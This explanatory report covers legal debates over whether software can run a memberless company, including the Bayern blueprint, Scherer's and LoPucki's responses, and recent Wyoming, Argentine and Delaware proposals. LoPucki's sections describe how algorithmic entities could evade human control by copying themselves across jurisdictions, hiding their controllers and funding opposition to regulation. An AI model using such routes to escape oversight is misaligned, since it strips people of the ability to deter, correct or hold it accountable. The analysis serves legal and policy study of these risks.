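# Companies run by algorithms: the 2017 blueprint by Bayern, Möslein and colleagues, and its critics

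## How the blueprint would place software inside a company

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which lets the holder own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies have it, but software does not. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern, Burri and four other legal scholars, examines whether software could get most of the benefit by acting through a company with few or no humans left in it. The article sets out a five-step way to build such a company and looks for equivalents in the law of the United States, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Of two American lawyers who responded, Matthew Scherer argued that the statutes do not allow such a company, while Lynn LoPucki argued that they do and that the result endangers humanity.

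In the blueprint, "autonomous systems" means any software that makes decisions without a human approving each one, from a simple rule-based service to an advanced AI.

### Legal personhood and the flexible company

In *Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Shawn Bayern, the Florida State University law professor who began this line of work, explains that a robot cannot legally buy a house because nobody can put the title in its name and it has no power to make the contract of sale. Bayern's earlier article, *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. Under the Restatement, a computer program can be neither a principal (someone on whose behalf another acts) nor an agent (the one who acts). It is a tool, and the legal consequences of what it does fall on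 the person who uses it. For example, when a bank's trading program buys shares, the bank is the buyer.

Companies show that a legal person need not be human. Courts and legislatures treat an organisation as if it were an individual because this saves them from inventing separate rules for how each kind of organisation sues or holds land. Bayern (2021), in *Business Law Beyond Business*, traces how founders have gained freedom over a company's internal structure since the first chartered companies. Legislatures at first created corporations one at a time, each for a stated purpose. By the middle of the twentieth century a corporation could pursue any lawful business, but statutes still required yearly shareholder meetings and a board of at least three directors. Anyone with a list of the shareholders and directors knew nearly everything about who governed it. Later statutes let shareholders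 rearrange the powers of shareholders and directors by agreement, and even abolish the board.

The limited liability company (LLC), which dates from 1977 and had spread across the United States by the 1990s, took this furthest. It is a legal person separate from its owners, the "members", who are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. A private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how it makes decisions. LLC statutes contain a few mandatory rules, which no agreement can alter, and many default rules, which apply unless the founders choose something else. The stated policy of Delaware's statute is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". Much of the argument about software in companies is about which rules are mandatory and which are defaults.

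### From Bitcoin to the blueprint

The idea started with Bitcoin. As Bayern observed in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bitcoin lets a program receive and spend something of value without a bank account in anyone's name. A program that stores backup copies could charge its customers and pay for its own disk space. Software running a network of vending machines could hire people to refill them, and pay the workers once it had checked the job. Such a program would have money but no legal standing, so it could not own the machines or sue a supplier.

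In 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that ends up without owners by buying back all its own shares. Bayern found a shorter route through the limited liability company (LLC), using the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states had adopted. Its drafters foresaw that an LLC might temporarily have no members. In a family company, for instance, the surviving parent might die and the children might have thirty days to decide whether to join. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the act also lists the provisions that an operating agreement may not change, and this rule is not among them. Bayern concluded that founders could override the rule and let a memberless company, which still exists in law after its last owner has gone, run indefinitely.

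The 2016 article, first published in an American journal in 2015, no longer relied on Bitcoin and extended the argument to autonomous systems in general. Häusermann, a Swiss lawyer, then examined the proposal under Swiss law in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*. Bayern, Häusermann and four others later wrote the 2017 paper. More recently, *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument* (Brensing, 2026) also draws on company law, for a two-tier corporate structure through which advanced AI systems would operate.

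The six authors took no position on whether anyone should do this. They wrote for system designers and regulators, including readers "alarmed at the possibility", and accepted that policymakers might want to encourage, oppose or steer such companies. *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, Burri's short summary of the joint paper, repeats the disclaimer despite its title. Bayern does take a position when writing alone in the 2021 book, where he calls the results likely to be useful and unlikely to be dangerous.

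### The equivalence principle

The blueprint relies on what Bayern and colleagues call the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle. Under this principle, an operating agreement or other founding document can adopt "the state or actions of arbitrary physical systems" as the company's acts.

Contracts already depend on outside facts. A buyer may promise to purchase a house only if satisfied with an inspection. Bayern replaces the inspection with the output of a program that combines inspection data, and the condition works the same way. Some firms already pay their owners by formulas that only software calculates, as Bayern noted in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), and the result binds them even if no human follows the details. An operating agreement can go further and provide that the company buys, sells or hires whenever the software produces a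 given output.

The only technical requirement is that the software's output be verifiable, meaning that someone can prove it to a court. The software does not have to be intelligent. According to Bayern, a dog could control a company if the operating agreement named conditions that the dog could trigger. A lawmaker who accepted the principle would therefore not have to decide whether a machine thinks or feels before its outputs could have legal effect.

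The five steps require only that an agreement can give legal force to an algorithm's results. "Equivalence" is a stronger claim, because a court can interpret a contract in light of what the parties meant, while a computer runs code as written. The company is the legal person, not the software that supplies its decisions.

### Five steps, and a storage service with no owner

The paper takes its recipe for an American LLC from Bayern's earlier article:

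1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder enters into an operating agreement that governs the company's conduct.
3. That agreement commits the company to act as the autonomous system determines.
4. The founder transfers to the company whatever equipment the system runs on.
5. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members.

One of the paper's two examples is an automated cloud-storage service. It takes payment online, perhaps in cryptocurrency, and uses the money to reserve space from large providers such as Amazon or Oracle. It also retrieves files for customers without human help, and its contracts cover only what its algorithms can do.

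To put this service into a company, the founder forms the LLC and writes an operating agreement. Under the agreement, the company accepts a customer when the software records a payment, and rents space when the software orders it. The agreement must also set aside the 90-day rule, or the company will dissolve three months after the founder leaves. The founder then hands over the servers and any rights in the code. The company now owns the software that directs it, but the founder, as sole member, can still rewrite the agreement at will. The fifth step ends that power. Customers now have a contract with the company and can sue it if their files disappear, and a storage provider can sue it for unpaid bills.

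Someone has to answer those lawsuits, because a defendant who never responds loses by default. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) suggests that the founder put a lawyer on retainer from the start, with authority only to defend the company. The company would still be subject to ordinary regulation, and the state could bring proceedings to dissolve it.

The controversy is about whether the founder can withdraw and leave the LLC without members. Nobody disputes that one person can form an LLC or that an LLC can own servers. In case a statute requires members, Bayern offers a variant that this report calls a cross-owned pair. The founder forms two LLCs with suitable operating agreements, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both. Each LLC is then the other's only member, and no human owns either.

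The paper's other example shows why someone might give away a working business. In 1996 the entrepreneur Brewster Kahle founded the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages and other data, which has a board and employees. Bayern and colleagues imagine a founder who wants a similar archive to last forever and does not trust future managers with it. This founder would endow the software, let it run the archive, and give up the power to interfere.

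### What four countries allow

Bayern, Möslein and colleagues found no company form elsewhere as accommodating as the American LLC. The table gives their findings on the law as of 2017.

| Legal form | Can it exist without members? | Which humans must remain |
|---|---|---|
| US LLC | Yes, under some state statutes, on the authors' reading | None |
| German GmbH | For a transitional period, on the prevailing view | A director; in the authors' conclusion, also a member |
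| Swiss stock corporation or LLC | No | At least one director or managing officer |
| Swiss foundation | Yes, always | A board of trustees, normally three or more |
| UK company | Not examined | At least one director |
| UK limited liability partnership | In theory, but not stably | None directly, if two companies are the members |

Even on US law, the authors are more cautious than the paper's reputation suggests. They concede that state LLC statutes "often do not permit or envision this particular type of independent ...". Their best evidence is New York's statute, which allows an LLC to continue without members for 180 days or for any other period that the operating agreement provides. Bayern also counts more than twenty states whose LLC laws derive from the model act with the 90-day default.

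Germany's counterpart is the *Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung* (GmbH), which dates from 1892. Since 1980, one person has been able to found a GmbH alone. Bayern and colleagues read the statute as requiring that person to be human, although they quote only the words "one person or several persons", and many GmbHs have another company as their sole member. A GmbH can lose its last member by acquiring its own shares, or by inheriting them when the member dies. German lawyers have argued about the resulting "Keinmann-GmbH", or no-man company, since Max Hachenburg wrote about it in 1915. Hachenburg thought such a company could last indefinitely. Others held that any act leading to a GmbH without members must be void, which is hard to maintain when inheritance law can produce one. Most scholars now accept the memberless GmbH for a transitional period before dissolution, but they disagree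 on whether dissolution begins automatically or someone must start it.

Bayern, Möslein and colleagues respond to one of the main objections in this old dispute, that a company without members has no body capable of making decisions. They argue that an autonomous system could fill the gap because it makes decisions. This does not answer the objection that a memberless GmbH would let founders evade the law of foundations. It also conflicts with a separate rule that only natural persons may be directors of a GmbH. Bayern and his colleagues thought that rule might be open to constitutional challenge, but Germany's Constitutional Court had upheld a similar provision in January 2016. They conclude that a human member must stay to "chaperone" the software.

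Swiss law is stricter about ownership. A stock corporation may not hold all its own shares, because it cannot vote them and nobody would be left to vote at the annual meeting. For the same reason, a subsidiary may not own all of its parent, so two companies cannot wholly own each other. Every Swiss company also needs a human director. Software could manage the business day to day, and the director could follow all its decisions, but would risk personal liability for them. A Swiss LLC is no better or worse suited to this purpose than a stock corporation.

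The Swiss foundation looks more promising because it never has members. It is a fund dedicated to a purpose. That purpose must benefit somebody, so a foundation that ran software for the software's own sake might not qualify, but the authors thought both the storage service and the archive would qualify. The drawbacks are a board of human trustees and permanent government supervision.

In the United Kingdom an ordinary company must have at least one human director. Parliament had also voted in 2015 to ban companies from serving as directors, though the ban was not yet in force when Bayern, Möslein and colleagues wrote. They preferred the limited liability partnership (LLP), which has legal personhood, needs no board and is governed by a private agreement. An LLP needs two members, and both may be companies. Those companies could agree to treat the software's acts as the partnership's own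 and to stay out of daily business. No human would be a member, but if the two members were UK companies, each would still need a human director.

A bolder version has both members withdraw at once. The LLP statute makes a member who carries on the business alone for more than six months personally liable, but here no member would remain. No rule dissolves the partnership automatically, though a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because there would be no member to sign the accounts. Bayern, Möslein and colleagues advise keeping two members. They take some encouragement from *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), in which English judges accepted the one-person company although many had believed that the statute did not intend it.

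Except for the Swiss foundation, these routes to a memberless company all rely on rules for the period after the last owner leaves and before a new one arrives or the company ends. Bayern, Möslein and colleagues ask whether founders should be able to extend that period forever, and leave the question to lawmakers.

A founder can also look for a jurisdiction with suitable law. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts judge a company's internal governance by the law of the state where it was formed, so one permissive state might be enough for such a company to operate throughout the country. Bayern, Möslein and colleagues were less sure that this would work abroad. A US LLC may be able to do business in Germany, but countries recognise one another's companies on the assumption that they know how people use those companies. They expected legal challenges both where a founder set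 up such a company and where its activities had effects.

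## Whether the law allows a company with no human in control

Bayern and colleagues had doubts about their own blueprint because it makes permanent use of rules meant for a short phase, such as winding up, when a company pays its debts and closes. They ask how long such a phase may last and whether a company could make new contracts during it, as a storage service would have to do every day. They also ask whether a change as large as legal personhood for AI should rest on rules "designed to perform a very different function". They leave this open, but observe that temporary legal arrangements have more than once become permanent.

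### Scherer's objection

A similar doubt is central to Scherer's objection, which he first raised in three 2017 blog posts and then developed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, reads the posts as arguing that both New York law and the uniform act that many states have copied allow an LLC to lack members only briefly.

The answer depends on how LLC statutes treat a company with no members. In New York, an LLC can survive the loss of its last member for "one hundred eighty days or such other period" as its operating agreement provides. Under the uniform act, an LLC dissolves by default after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

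Scherer relies on other parts of the statutes to argue that no founder can extend these periods forever. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Scherer concludes, in a sentence that Bayern quotes, that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". Under the uniform act, either members or managers run an LLC, and Scherer argues that courts would not recognise one that has neither. New York's legislature also referred to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer calls a "legislative Freudian slip" and takes as a sign that it wanted humans in ultimate control. Scherer also argues more broadly that law exists to order human affairs, and that judges would refuse to apply a statute literally if the result was absurd.

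### Bayern's reply on the wording

Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that this argument relies too heavily on definitions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a separate section of the same statute provides for LLCs with no members. Under the uniform act, a "member-managed" LLC is any LLC that is not manager-managed, so even an LLC without members fits one of the two categories. The commission behind the uniform acts instructs its drafters to keep substantive rules out of definitions. The words "him or her" cannot exclude legal persons, because New York companies have managed other companies for decades.

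Memberless LLCs are also less unusual than Scherer suggests. Virginia law and the uniform act both allow an LLC to start without members. Founders use such provisions for "shelf" companies, which they register in advance and keep until they need them. Virginia also sets no default deadline for finding a new member after the last one leaves.

The two also disagree about what happens when an LLC dissolves. Scherer quotes a 1934 New York judgment that equates a corporation's dissolution with its "utter extinction". Bayern points out that New York's highest court reversed that judgment the following year. Under modern statutes, a dissolved company can still sue and sell its assets while someone winds it up, which may take years. Bayern concludes that software could direct even a dissolved company. That would be of limited use to a founder, because the company would be closing down.

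Bayern is more persuasive than his critics on definitions, but the argument about time is closer. The uniform act does not list the 90-day rule among its mandatory rules, which is good evidence that founders may alter it. But a power to lengthen a grace period is not obviously a power to remove the time limit, and New York's phrase "such other period" fits a period that ends. Shelf companies do not settle the question either, because they are meant to lack an owner only until someone acquires them.

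### Structures that avoid the question

Bayern also describes two structures that do not need a memberless company. One is the cross-owned pair, in which each LLC is the other's member, so both have the member that Scherer's reading requires. Corporate law restricts similar arrangements. In Delaware, a subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent, because the parent's directors could use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes generally contain no such rule. Bayern adds that neither LLC would need to vote anyway, since the operating agreements leave the decisions to software.

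The other structure keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern builds "vetogates" into the operating agreement, borrowing political scientists' word for points at which opponents can block a bill. For example, a founder could pick 1,000 members almost at random, pay each a small sum to join, and require 990 votes for any new business decision or amendment to the agreement. If twenty members accept a further payment to always vote no, no proposal can get more than 980 votes. Four sympathetic founders could achieve much the same by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere. A member could still ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, but judges rarely agree.

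According to Bayern, courts could hardly police any of this. Operating agreements are private, so an opponent would have to discover that software ran the company and then prove it, while the people behind the company could rewrite the agreement during the case or lie about it. Two companies that own each other might be in different states, and a promoter could invent a member. Bayern presents this as a practical point, separate from the legal one. It doesn't show that the arrangement is legal, because a false filing is still false even if nobody detects it.

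Bayern answers the charge of absurdity by asking how a case would reach a judge. In his example, a robot directs an LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. Bayern doubts that anyone has wronged them and sees no sensible remedy, since the seller can hardly take back the house and also keep the money. If such a company does harm, the law can respond to the harm, as it should when people abuse ordinary LLCs. One-person companies once looked just as strange. Lawmakers also seemed to be moving towards governance by software, since Vermont had authorised LLCs governed "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology".

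The example favours Bayern's argument because neighbours are weak plaintiffs. An unpaid creditor or a tax authority would have a much clearer interest in asking who controls the company. Bayern accepts that the state, or another party with the right to sue, could seek to dissolve it.

Bayern's last claim is that one permissive state would be enough, because of the internal affairs doctrine. This is mostly right, but LoPucki lists exceptions. California applies its own law to some companies registered elsewhere but located mainly in California, and New York regulates some internal affairs of outside companies that do business there.

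### LoPucki's test in Delaware

LoPucki thinks such companies would endanger humanity but agrees with Bayern that the law permits them. They disagree about how to form one. LoPucki calls Bayern's claim about memberless LLCs "questionable" under both the New York and the uniform statutes, citing Scherer's posts. The cross-owned pair, which LoPucki calls a "dyad", avoids the problem because one LLC may be a member of another. LoPucki therefore considers algorithmic entities, in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation, "probably possible" under the LLC statutes of all or nearly all US states.

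LoPucki concluded that no human need take part in managing a Delaware corporation. Bayern had thought an autonomous corporation impossible because corporate statutes require a board of human directors. But Delaware's statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate stated that it would have no board and that a company called BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. LoPucki based the conclusion partly on this result and partly on other scholars' reading of the statute.

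The test shows that Delaware's registry will charter a corporation that openly has no board and names an LLC as its manager. It does not show that a court would uphold the arrangement, because the registry was not deciding a dispute. The charter also did not take humans out of the company, since whoever controlled the LLC controlled the corporation.

To remove the humans, LoPucki would form two corporations that manage each other. The subsidiary would issue all its shares to the parent, and the parent would issue none. The founder, also a company, would give up any claim to the parent and then dissolve, leaving nobody who could demand shares in the parent. A 1987 Delaware Supreme Court judgment gives some support to circular structures. The court let a Delaware subsidiary vote the shares it held in its Panamanian parent, because Panama's law governed the parent and allowed it. The case was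 about voting rights and did not involve software.

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in Northwestern's law review, disputes LoPucki's view of corporations. It argues that current law requires corporations to have human managers and lets legal persons manage only other kinds of firm. On either view, the LLC is the safer choice for a founder.

### Eight jurisdictions outside the United States

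LoPucki then examined common company forms in eight other jurisdictions and reported on the most accommodating form in each. The table gives the main findings, from most to least receptive.

| Legal form | Does the law ban circular ownership? | Which humans must the company have? |
|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | No | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company (United Arab Emirates) | Weakly | None |
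| UK company | Yes | One director |
| Chinese LLC | No | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH | No | One director |
| Japanese LLC | No | A representative |
| Indian limited liability partnership | No | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | Yes | A managing director |

None of the eight jurisdictions allows a company without members, so LoPucki relies on companies that own one another. If a founder's home country bans circular ownership, the founder could set it up across several countries, including some that keep no record of owners.

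LoPucki agrees with Bayern and colleagues that Swiss law bans circular ownership and requires a human manager, and that a UK company needs one human director. Bayern and colleagues conclude that the UK rule prevents software from controlling a company alone, so they turned to partnerships. LoPucki suggests appointing two companies as additional directors to outvote the human. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015 that would prevent this, but it was not yet in force when the blueprint appeared.

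The larger difference is over whether a legally required human prevents an algorithm from controlling the company. LoPucki regards these people as mere agents whom the owner can instruct and replace at will, except in Switzerland and China. An algorithm that controlled the owner would therefore control the company. But LoPucki concedes that almost every jurisdiction forbids shareholders to dominate directors in this way. So in much of the table, software can fully control a company only if a director disregards a legal duty.

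Bayern and colleagues state that the member (owner) of a German GmbH must be a natural person, while LoPucki states that it may be a company. The statute supports LoPucki. Section 1 lets "one person or several persons" form a GmbH, without limiting this to humans. When the legislature wanted to require a human, it said so, as in section 6(2): "Only a natural person of full legal capacity may be a director." German law therefore requires a human director, and Bayern and colleagues were wrong to conclude that a human member must also stay. It is less certain whether two GmbHs may wholly own each other. LoPucki finds no ban, but cites a section about a GmbH buying its own shares, which is weak support.

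### Courts and legislatures

Scholars still disagreed in 2026. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers companies without human managers "likely prohibited" and calls their lawfulness beyond the 90 days uncertain. A footnote in the same article gives the opposing argument, which is that the uniform act lists its mandatory rules, and lawyers often infer that a legislature meant to leave out whatever such a list omits. When discussing corporations, Fagan also assumes that a chain of corporate owners leads back to human managers. The chain never reaches a human if two companies own each other, so this assumption does not answer LoPucki's argument.

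No court appears to have ruled on a company of this kind. Bayern and colleagues knew of no litigation over the British routes. Bayern used an imagined lawsuit to make his argument in 2019, and Fagan treated the question as open seven years later.

Legislatures have come closer to allowing a company with no human in control. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, notes that several states had recently changed their law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code. An act of the Wyoming Legislature (2021) covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which people run together through programs on a blockchain. It allows an "algorithmically managed" LLC but requires at least one member. Under the current text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes* (2026), management belongs to the members, alone or together with smart contracts (programs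 that carry out an agreement automatically), and it must be possible to change those programs.

Wyoming also requires human control. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Statement of Intent to Dissolve*, the form for closing an LLC registered as a DAO, lists as a ground for dissolution that the organisation "is no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". This is the nearest thing to a legislative ruling on the blueprint, and it rules out a company with no human in control, though only for LLCs that register as DAOs. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a law clinic's work on whether an AI could be the managing member of a Wyoming DAO. Even if it could, a human would have to keep control.

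*Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses laws against AI personhood in Idaho and Utah. Such laws may not affect the blueprint, in which the company is the legal person and the software is its property.

Two proposals from 2026 would explicitly permit companies run by AI, but both still require a human. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent one of them, a bill, to the Senate in May, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Despite that headline, the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026).

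Delaware has proposed a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company, that an AI agent could use to sign contracts, own property and be sued, within a trial scheme that regulators supervise (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The company would still need one human (Cawley 2026, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*). On October 26, James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*). The state was still considering the law on November 19 (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

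## LoPucki's argument that such companies are dangerous and cannot be controlled

LoPucki agrees with Bayern that software could control a company, but finds this alarming. For the danger of AI itself, LoPucki relies on other sources, including warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, and a survey in which 31% of the responding experts expected human-level AI to turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. LoPucki's own argument is that legal personhood would make harmful software more dangerous, and that governments would struggle to revoke that personhood.

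### What a company gives to software

Software can do great damage without a company. LoPucki gives the example of a program that encrypts people's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin. It can collect the ransom without an identity, but it needs one to open a bank account or rent an office with the proceeds.

A false human identity would be a poor substitute for a company. Creating one is a crime, someone may expose it at any time, and business partners sooner or later expect to meet the person. Registering a company is legal, and nobody finds it odd if a company sends different people to different meetings.

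An American company also has constitutional rights. It can resist unreasonable searches and, since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* judgment of 2010, spend money to influence elections. LoPucki expects that wealthy algorithmic entities could use such spending, perhaps anonymously, to oppose laws against them. Bayern (2021), in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of ‘Autonomous Organizations’*, sets constitutional rights aside and points out that legal persons need not all have the same rights, since nobody thinks corporations can marry. Courts or legislatures could therefore give software-run companies fewer rights than others. Until they do, a software-run company registered as an ordinary LLC has the same rights as any other LLC.

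LoPucki gives several reasons someone might launch such a company and give up control of it. A terrorist could set it to raise money or carry out attacks. Other founders might want to benefit a person or a cause, or to control how their wealth is used after death. Some might act out of curiosity, like the people who wrote early computer viruses for no profit, and some might hope to escape liability for what the software does. A simple business could run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars. LoPucki expects these companies to do best in crime, where having no body to arrest helps most, and repeats one commentator's suggestion of an automated brokerage for assassins.

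### The willing collaborator

Bayern had seen few drawbacks in memberless companies, because software could already do much the same with "a single willing collaborator that is already a legal person". Companies own most AI programs, and the people who run those companies can let a program decide as much as they like. If they let it decide everything, the company looks the same from outside as one with no humans.

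LoPucki replies that companies without humans would be more ruthless, harder to deter and easier to copy. He argues that there are things even the most unscrupulous person won't do, while software may understand the harm it does and be indifferent to it. This does not fully answer Bayern, because the collaborator in his scenario has agreed not to interfere and may not even know what the software is doing. But a passive owner still has the legal power to step in, and might use it when contacted by the police.

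LoPucki's argument about deterrence is stronger. The state can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and colleagues can apply pressure. Someone who plans a bombing may also die in it, whereas an algorithmic entity risks only the resources it spends. LoPucki concludes that nobody can deter such an entity from its goals, but allows that threats might deter it from "particular means of achieving them". This is a large concession, because most law restricts how people pursue their goals, as when a fine discourages a factory owner from polluting without removing the desire for profit.

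Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law could deter AI systems by putting their property at risk. Whatever its goals, an AI agent needs money and computing power, so it has reason to avoid paying damages. The paper proposes an "A-corp", a company run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans, which can act only with a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, since any other AI might waste or steal the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money and the survivors to behave like single agents that respond to liability.

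Nobody has tested this prediction about incentives on real companies, and it doesn't support the case for a company without owners. But it weakens LoPucki's claim that nobody could hold algorithmic entities responsible "in any meaningful way", at least for entities that need to stay in business, unlike a program built to carry out one attack and then stop.

LoPucki says that forming a company can take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, though not necessarily in the same place. Delaware charged $1,000 for its one-hour service. An algorithmic entity could set up a copy abroad and dissolve the original, or keep several copies so that a court order against one would not affect the others. Identical copies could also cooperate without communicating, because each could use its own code to predict what the others would do.

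LoPucki illustrates the advantage with ten jurisdictions that are each considering a ban, with a 90% chance of adoption in each. An entity with a copy in all ten would keep one copy on average (10 × 0.1), but it could still lose them all. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that every ban passes is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65%. With 44 jurisdictions, the chance of survival would exceed 99%.

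But governments often act together. If a scandal or a treaty led all ten to make the same decision, the average number of survivors would still be one, but the chance that any survived would fall to 10%. Coordination between governments therefore matters more than the severity of any one ban.

A human could also register ten companies and run the same software in each. But a court might then disregard the separation between them because one person controls them all, and that person's arrest would affect all ten. Finding ten trustworthy people to run them separately would take time. Removing the human therefore makes the copies safer, although copying is possible without doing so.

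### Many forms, easy moves and hidden controllers

LoPucki argues that algorithmic entities are hard to control because they can take many legal forms, move easily between countries, and keep their ownership secret.

Hundreds of states and countries offer thousands of kinds of company, and LoPucki argues that software could control many of them, including American partnerships. Companies listed on a US stock exchange are harder to control secretly, because anyone who controls more than 5% of the shares must disclose it. LoPucki imagines an algorithmic entity with 51% of a private equity firm that owns 40 million shares in a listed company. The entity would have to report 20.4 million of those shares as its own, and investigators would wonder why no human controlled it. LoPucki concludes that the entity could hide this only by committing securities fraud.

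Moving is easy because a company can change its place of registration without moving its offices or assets. It can sell everything to a new company abroad, merge with a foreign company, or convert into one. Delaware and Nevada let a foreign company register there while keeping its original registration, so it can leave if its home government turns hostile. Of the eight jurisdictions outside the United States that LoPucki surveyed, six allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one method. China and Japan allowed none of the methods.

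The internal affairs doctrine makes such moves worthwhile, because the law of the new place of registration decides whether humans must take part in running the company and what its founders must reveal. European law has a similar principle. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though its owners had chosen Britain to avoid Danish minimum capital rules.

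LoPucki accepts that even after a company moves its registration, a government can still seize any assets that remain in its territory and require the company to obey its rules in order to do business there. LoPucki also assumes, without arguing for it, that governments will fail to regulate the software directly. If they succeeded, the freedom to switch to another jurisdiction's company law would matter much less.

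The remaining obstacle is finding out who controls a company. Investigators look for the beneficial owner, the human who owns or controls it, whatever name appears on paper. When LoPucki wrote, Delaware asked companies to name the person filing the papers, a registered agent and a contact person, none of whom had to know who the owner was. LoPucki's test company, BA 230 Corporation, filed an annual report without naming a director, and Delaware still listed it as in good standing.

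LoPucki blames all three obstacles on charter competition, in which states and countries compete to sell company registrations by offering lighter rules. Fees and taxes on companies supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. The legal scholar Roberta Romano called this competition the "genius of American corporate law" because it makes states responsive to investors. Its defenders assume it affects only shareholders and managers, who have chosen to take part. LoPucki objects that company law also determines what the police can learn about a company and whom victims can sue. If companies can choose their regulator and would rather have none, the competition leads towards no meaningful regulation.

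The evidence for this prediction is mixed. In 2021 Bayern described new laws in Vermont and Wyoming as almost "safe harbors" for companies run by software, which is what charter competition would produce. But Wyoming still requires a human to keep control. China and Japan also restrict movement, which LoPucki says is because they use company law to regulate foreign investment rather than to raise revenue.

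### How easy it is to hide behind a company

The best evidence on secrecy comes from research by the political scientist J.C. Sharman, which LoPucki summarises. Sharman's team sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 corporate service providers, the businesses that form companies for clients, in 181 countries. International standards require these providers to identify their customers. Almost half did not ask for government-issued photo identification, which was the team's standard for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

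In an earlier and smaller study, Sharman emailed 54 providers in 22 countries on behalf of a fictitious consulting business. Of the 45 that gave valid replies, 28 required notarised or certified proof of identity and 17 did not. Sharman then formed two companies, one in the Seychelles with a bank account in Cyprus and one in Nevada whose founding documents did not name Sharman. The Nevada company opened an account with one of the five largest American banks after Sharman supplied a scan of a driving licence with an out-of-date address.

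These studies show that many providers ignored the standards. But most of the evidence consists of emailed answers, and a provider might have asked for more before completing the work. Identifying the customer also might not reveal the beneficial owner, who may be someone else. Both of Sharman's banks saw some proof of identity, so even the successful test relied on a real person's documents. It showed that a human can hide behind a company, but not that software could open the same account without a person supplying identification.

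Much of LoPucki's argument applies equally to any anonymous company. Human criminals also use companies to launder money, move those companies between countries and conceal who controls them. AI Frontiers' *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* describes an AI organisation that trades illegally on inside knowledge while the authorities are helpless because its human owners are anonymous. Only the claims about deterrence, and to a lesser extent those about ruthlessness and copying, depend on the company having no human controller. Ownership disclosure would therefore be useful even if nobody built the company in the blueprint.

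### Could legislatures simply change the law?

LoPucki believes that preventing or controlling algorithmic entities would take four legal changes:

1. Governments would regulate advanced AI directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers had installed them.
2. The law would prohibit algorithms from controlling companies.
3. Every company would have to reveal its beneficial owners.
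4. Countries would automate their cooperation so that they could trace international payments in real time, which would require changes to treaties.

Bayern wrote that legislatures could "easily amend the LLC acts" if they disliked the idea of companies run by algorithms. LoPucki objects that Bayern never explained what the amendment would contain. A state that passed one might lose registrations to other states, and founders could buy the same kind of company elsewhere. LoPucki adds that American courts might strike down some restrictions for interfering with interstate commerce or denying equal protection.

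A legislature can change its own statute, and Wyoming's requirement of human control shows that it may want to. But one state's amendment cannot stop founders from registering in another, as Bayern's own argument about a single permissive state implies. By 2021 Bayern was calling autonomous organisations "exceedingly difficult to prevent". Bayern had moved close to LoPucki on whether governments could stop them, but the two still disagreed about whether governments should want to.

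### The rise and retreat of ownership disclosure

LoPucki called ownership disclosure "not a presently viable reform" and cited an estimate that a 2016 bill to require it in the United States had a 1% chance of passing. He considered its successor, the proposed Corporate Transparency Act of 2017, a minimal measure. It would have required states to collect names, addresses and identity numbers, but not to verify them. Even so, it would have forced an algorithmic entity either to disclose that no human controlled it or to name a false owner. Investigators say that such front men usually confess when the police confront them.

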